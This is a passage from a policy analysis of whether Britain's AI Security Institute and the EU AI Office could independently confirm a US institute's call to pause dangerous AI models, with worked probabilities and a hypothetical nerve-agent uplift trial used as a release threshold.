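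Britain's stake is still different from America's. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Britain therefore has less of a lead to lose in a pause. Google DeepMind is based in London, but it belongs to an American company. British ministers want investment from American AI companies, which gives them a reason not to offend those companies. The committee hopes Britain will export AI testing and assurance services, but those exports would suffer if customers came to think British testers were too lenient.

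AISI's main weakness is access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) judges the institute highly effective so far but says it "has no legal power to compel companies to share models". The parliamentary committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of defined risk thresholds and of a power to halt a model's release. The institute can publish more freely than its American counterpart, but it could not call a binding pause either.

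The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that AISI lacks. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. Companies that disobey risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts AI used only for military or national security purposes, and the Commission's powers over sales in Europe don't clearly extend to a training run in California.

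Like the US institute, the AI Office has an economic mandate. The Commission decision that created it in January 2024 asks it to support AI that contributes to Europe's competitiveness and growth. But its incentive is the opposite of the US institute's, because a halt to American models might help European companies such as Mistral catch up. A European call to pause an American model would therefore be easy to dismiss on its own, but much harder to dismiss if the US institute agreed.

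The earlier worked example shows how much agreement can add. There, the reluctant US institute called a pause on 40 of the 100 dangerous models and 9 of the safe ones, so 82% of its calls were right. If the neutral institute from that example tested the same models independently, it would confirm 80% of the correct calls and only 5% of the false ones:

both call a pause: 32 ÷ (32 + 0.45) = 99%

That figure assumes the two bodies make different mistakes. If they used the same flawed test, the second body might repeat all nine of the US institute's false calls, and the figure would be 32 ÷ (32 + 9), or 78%, slightly worse than for the US call alone. The US and British institutes have often tested models jointly, which saves effort but makes the British result less useful as a check. For a pause call, the second body should use its own tasks and volunteers.

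Requiring both bodies to agree also makes under-calling worse, because they would stop only 32 of the 100 dangerous models. If either body could call a pause alone, they would stop 88, but only 62% of the calls would be right. A sensible compromise is to let each body publish its own findings at any time and require agreement only for a binding halt. If the British institute then warned about an American model and the US institute said nothing, people would at least know that the two disagreed.

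The second body might not see the model. Anthropic reportedly withheld one from AISI in September, and the June order would have required British testers to get a license from the US Commerce Department. A Chinese developer might also see Britain and the EU as allied with the US. Confirmation from a Chinese laboratory would persuade that developer more, but the provision in H.R. 9363 that allows the institute to work with foreign counterparts doesn't cover those in adversary countries.

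### A case with a threshold and two findings

Suppose Congress passes a law making the volunteer trial a threshold for every company selling AI models in the United States, and Britain and the EU adopt it too. Six months later, the US institute tests a new American model for its ability to help make a nerve agent. With the model's help, 27 of 40 volunteers succeed, one more than the threshold requires. AISI repeats the trial with its own volunteers and tasks, and 28 of 40 succeed. Both institutes publish their results. Under the law, every company must then stop releasing new models, and stop selling any that fail the test, until it has a safeguard that withstands a month of attacks.

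| Doubt | After the call |
|---|---|
| Is the danger real? | Mostly removed, though a trial with volunteers may overstate what real poisoners could do |
| Did officials choose the threshold to hit this company? | Removed, because they published it before the test |
| Did they set it at a level that suits American companies in general? | Remains |
| Did an earlier model cross it without anyone announcing the result? | Remains, unless every test is on a public list |
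| Have the companies stopped selling? | Removed, because customers can check |
| Are they still training larger models, or supplying this one to the military? | Remains |

An American voter who feared a cover-up would have good reason to believe this call. Someone who suspected regulatory capture would have less reason than usual to object, since the company with the most advanced product would lose sales first. They would still need to know whether small companies can afford the month of testing needed to start again.

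A French developer could rely on the British result and would mostly want to know whether American companies would return to the market before it did. A developer in Beijing would have better evidence of danger than any American institute has ever offered it, but it still couldn't see what was happening inside American data centers. That may be tolerable if the call only halts releases. If the law also stopped training, the developer would again have to trust that American companies were complying with the most important part of the call.

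How the pause ends could undo much of this. A small institute has to decide whose safeguard to test first, and a company could lose its customers if it has to wait a few weeks longer. Congress could require both bodies to approve each restart, in the order the companies applied, and to publish the dates. But H.R. 9363 offers testing agreements only to companies outside adversary countries. If the pause law kept that rule, Z.ai would have to stop on the same day as OpenAI but could not apply to restart.
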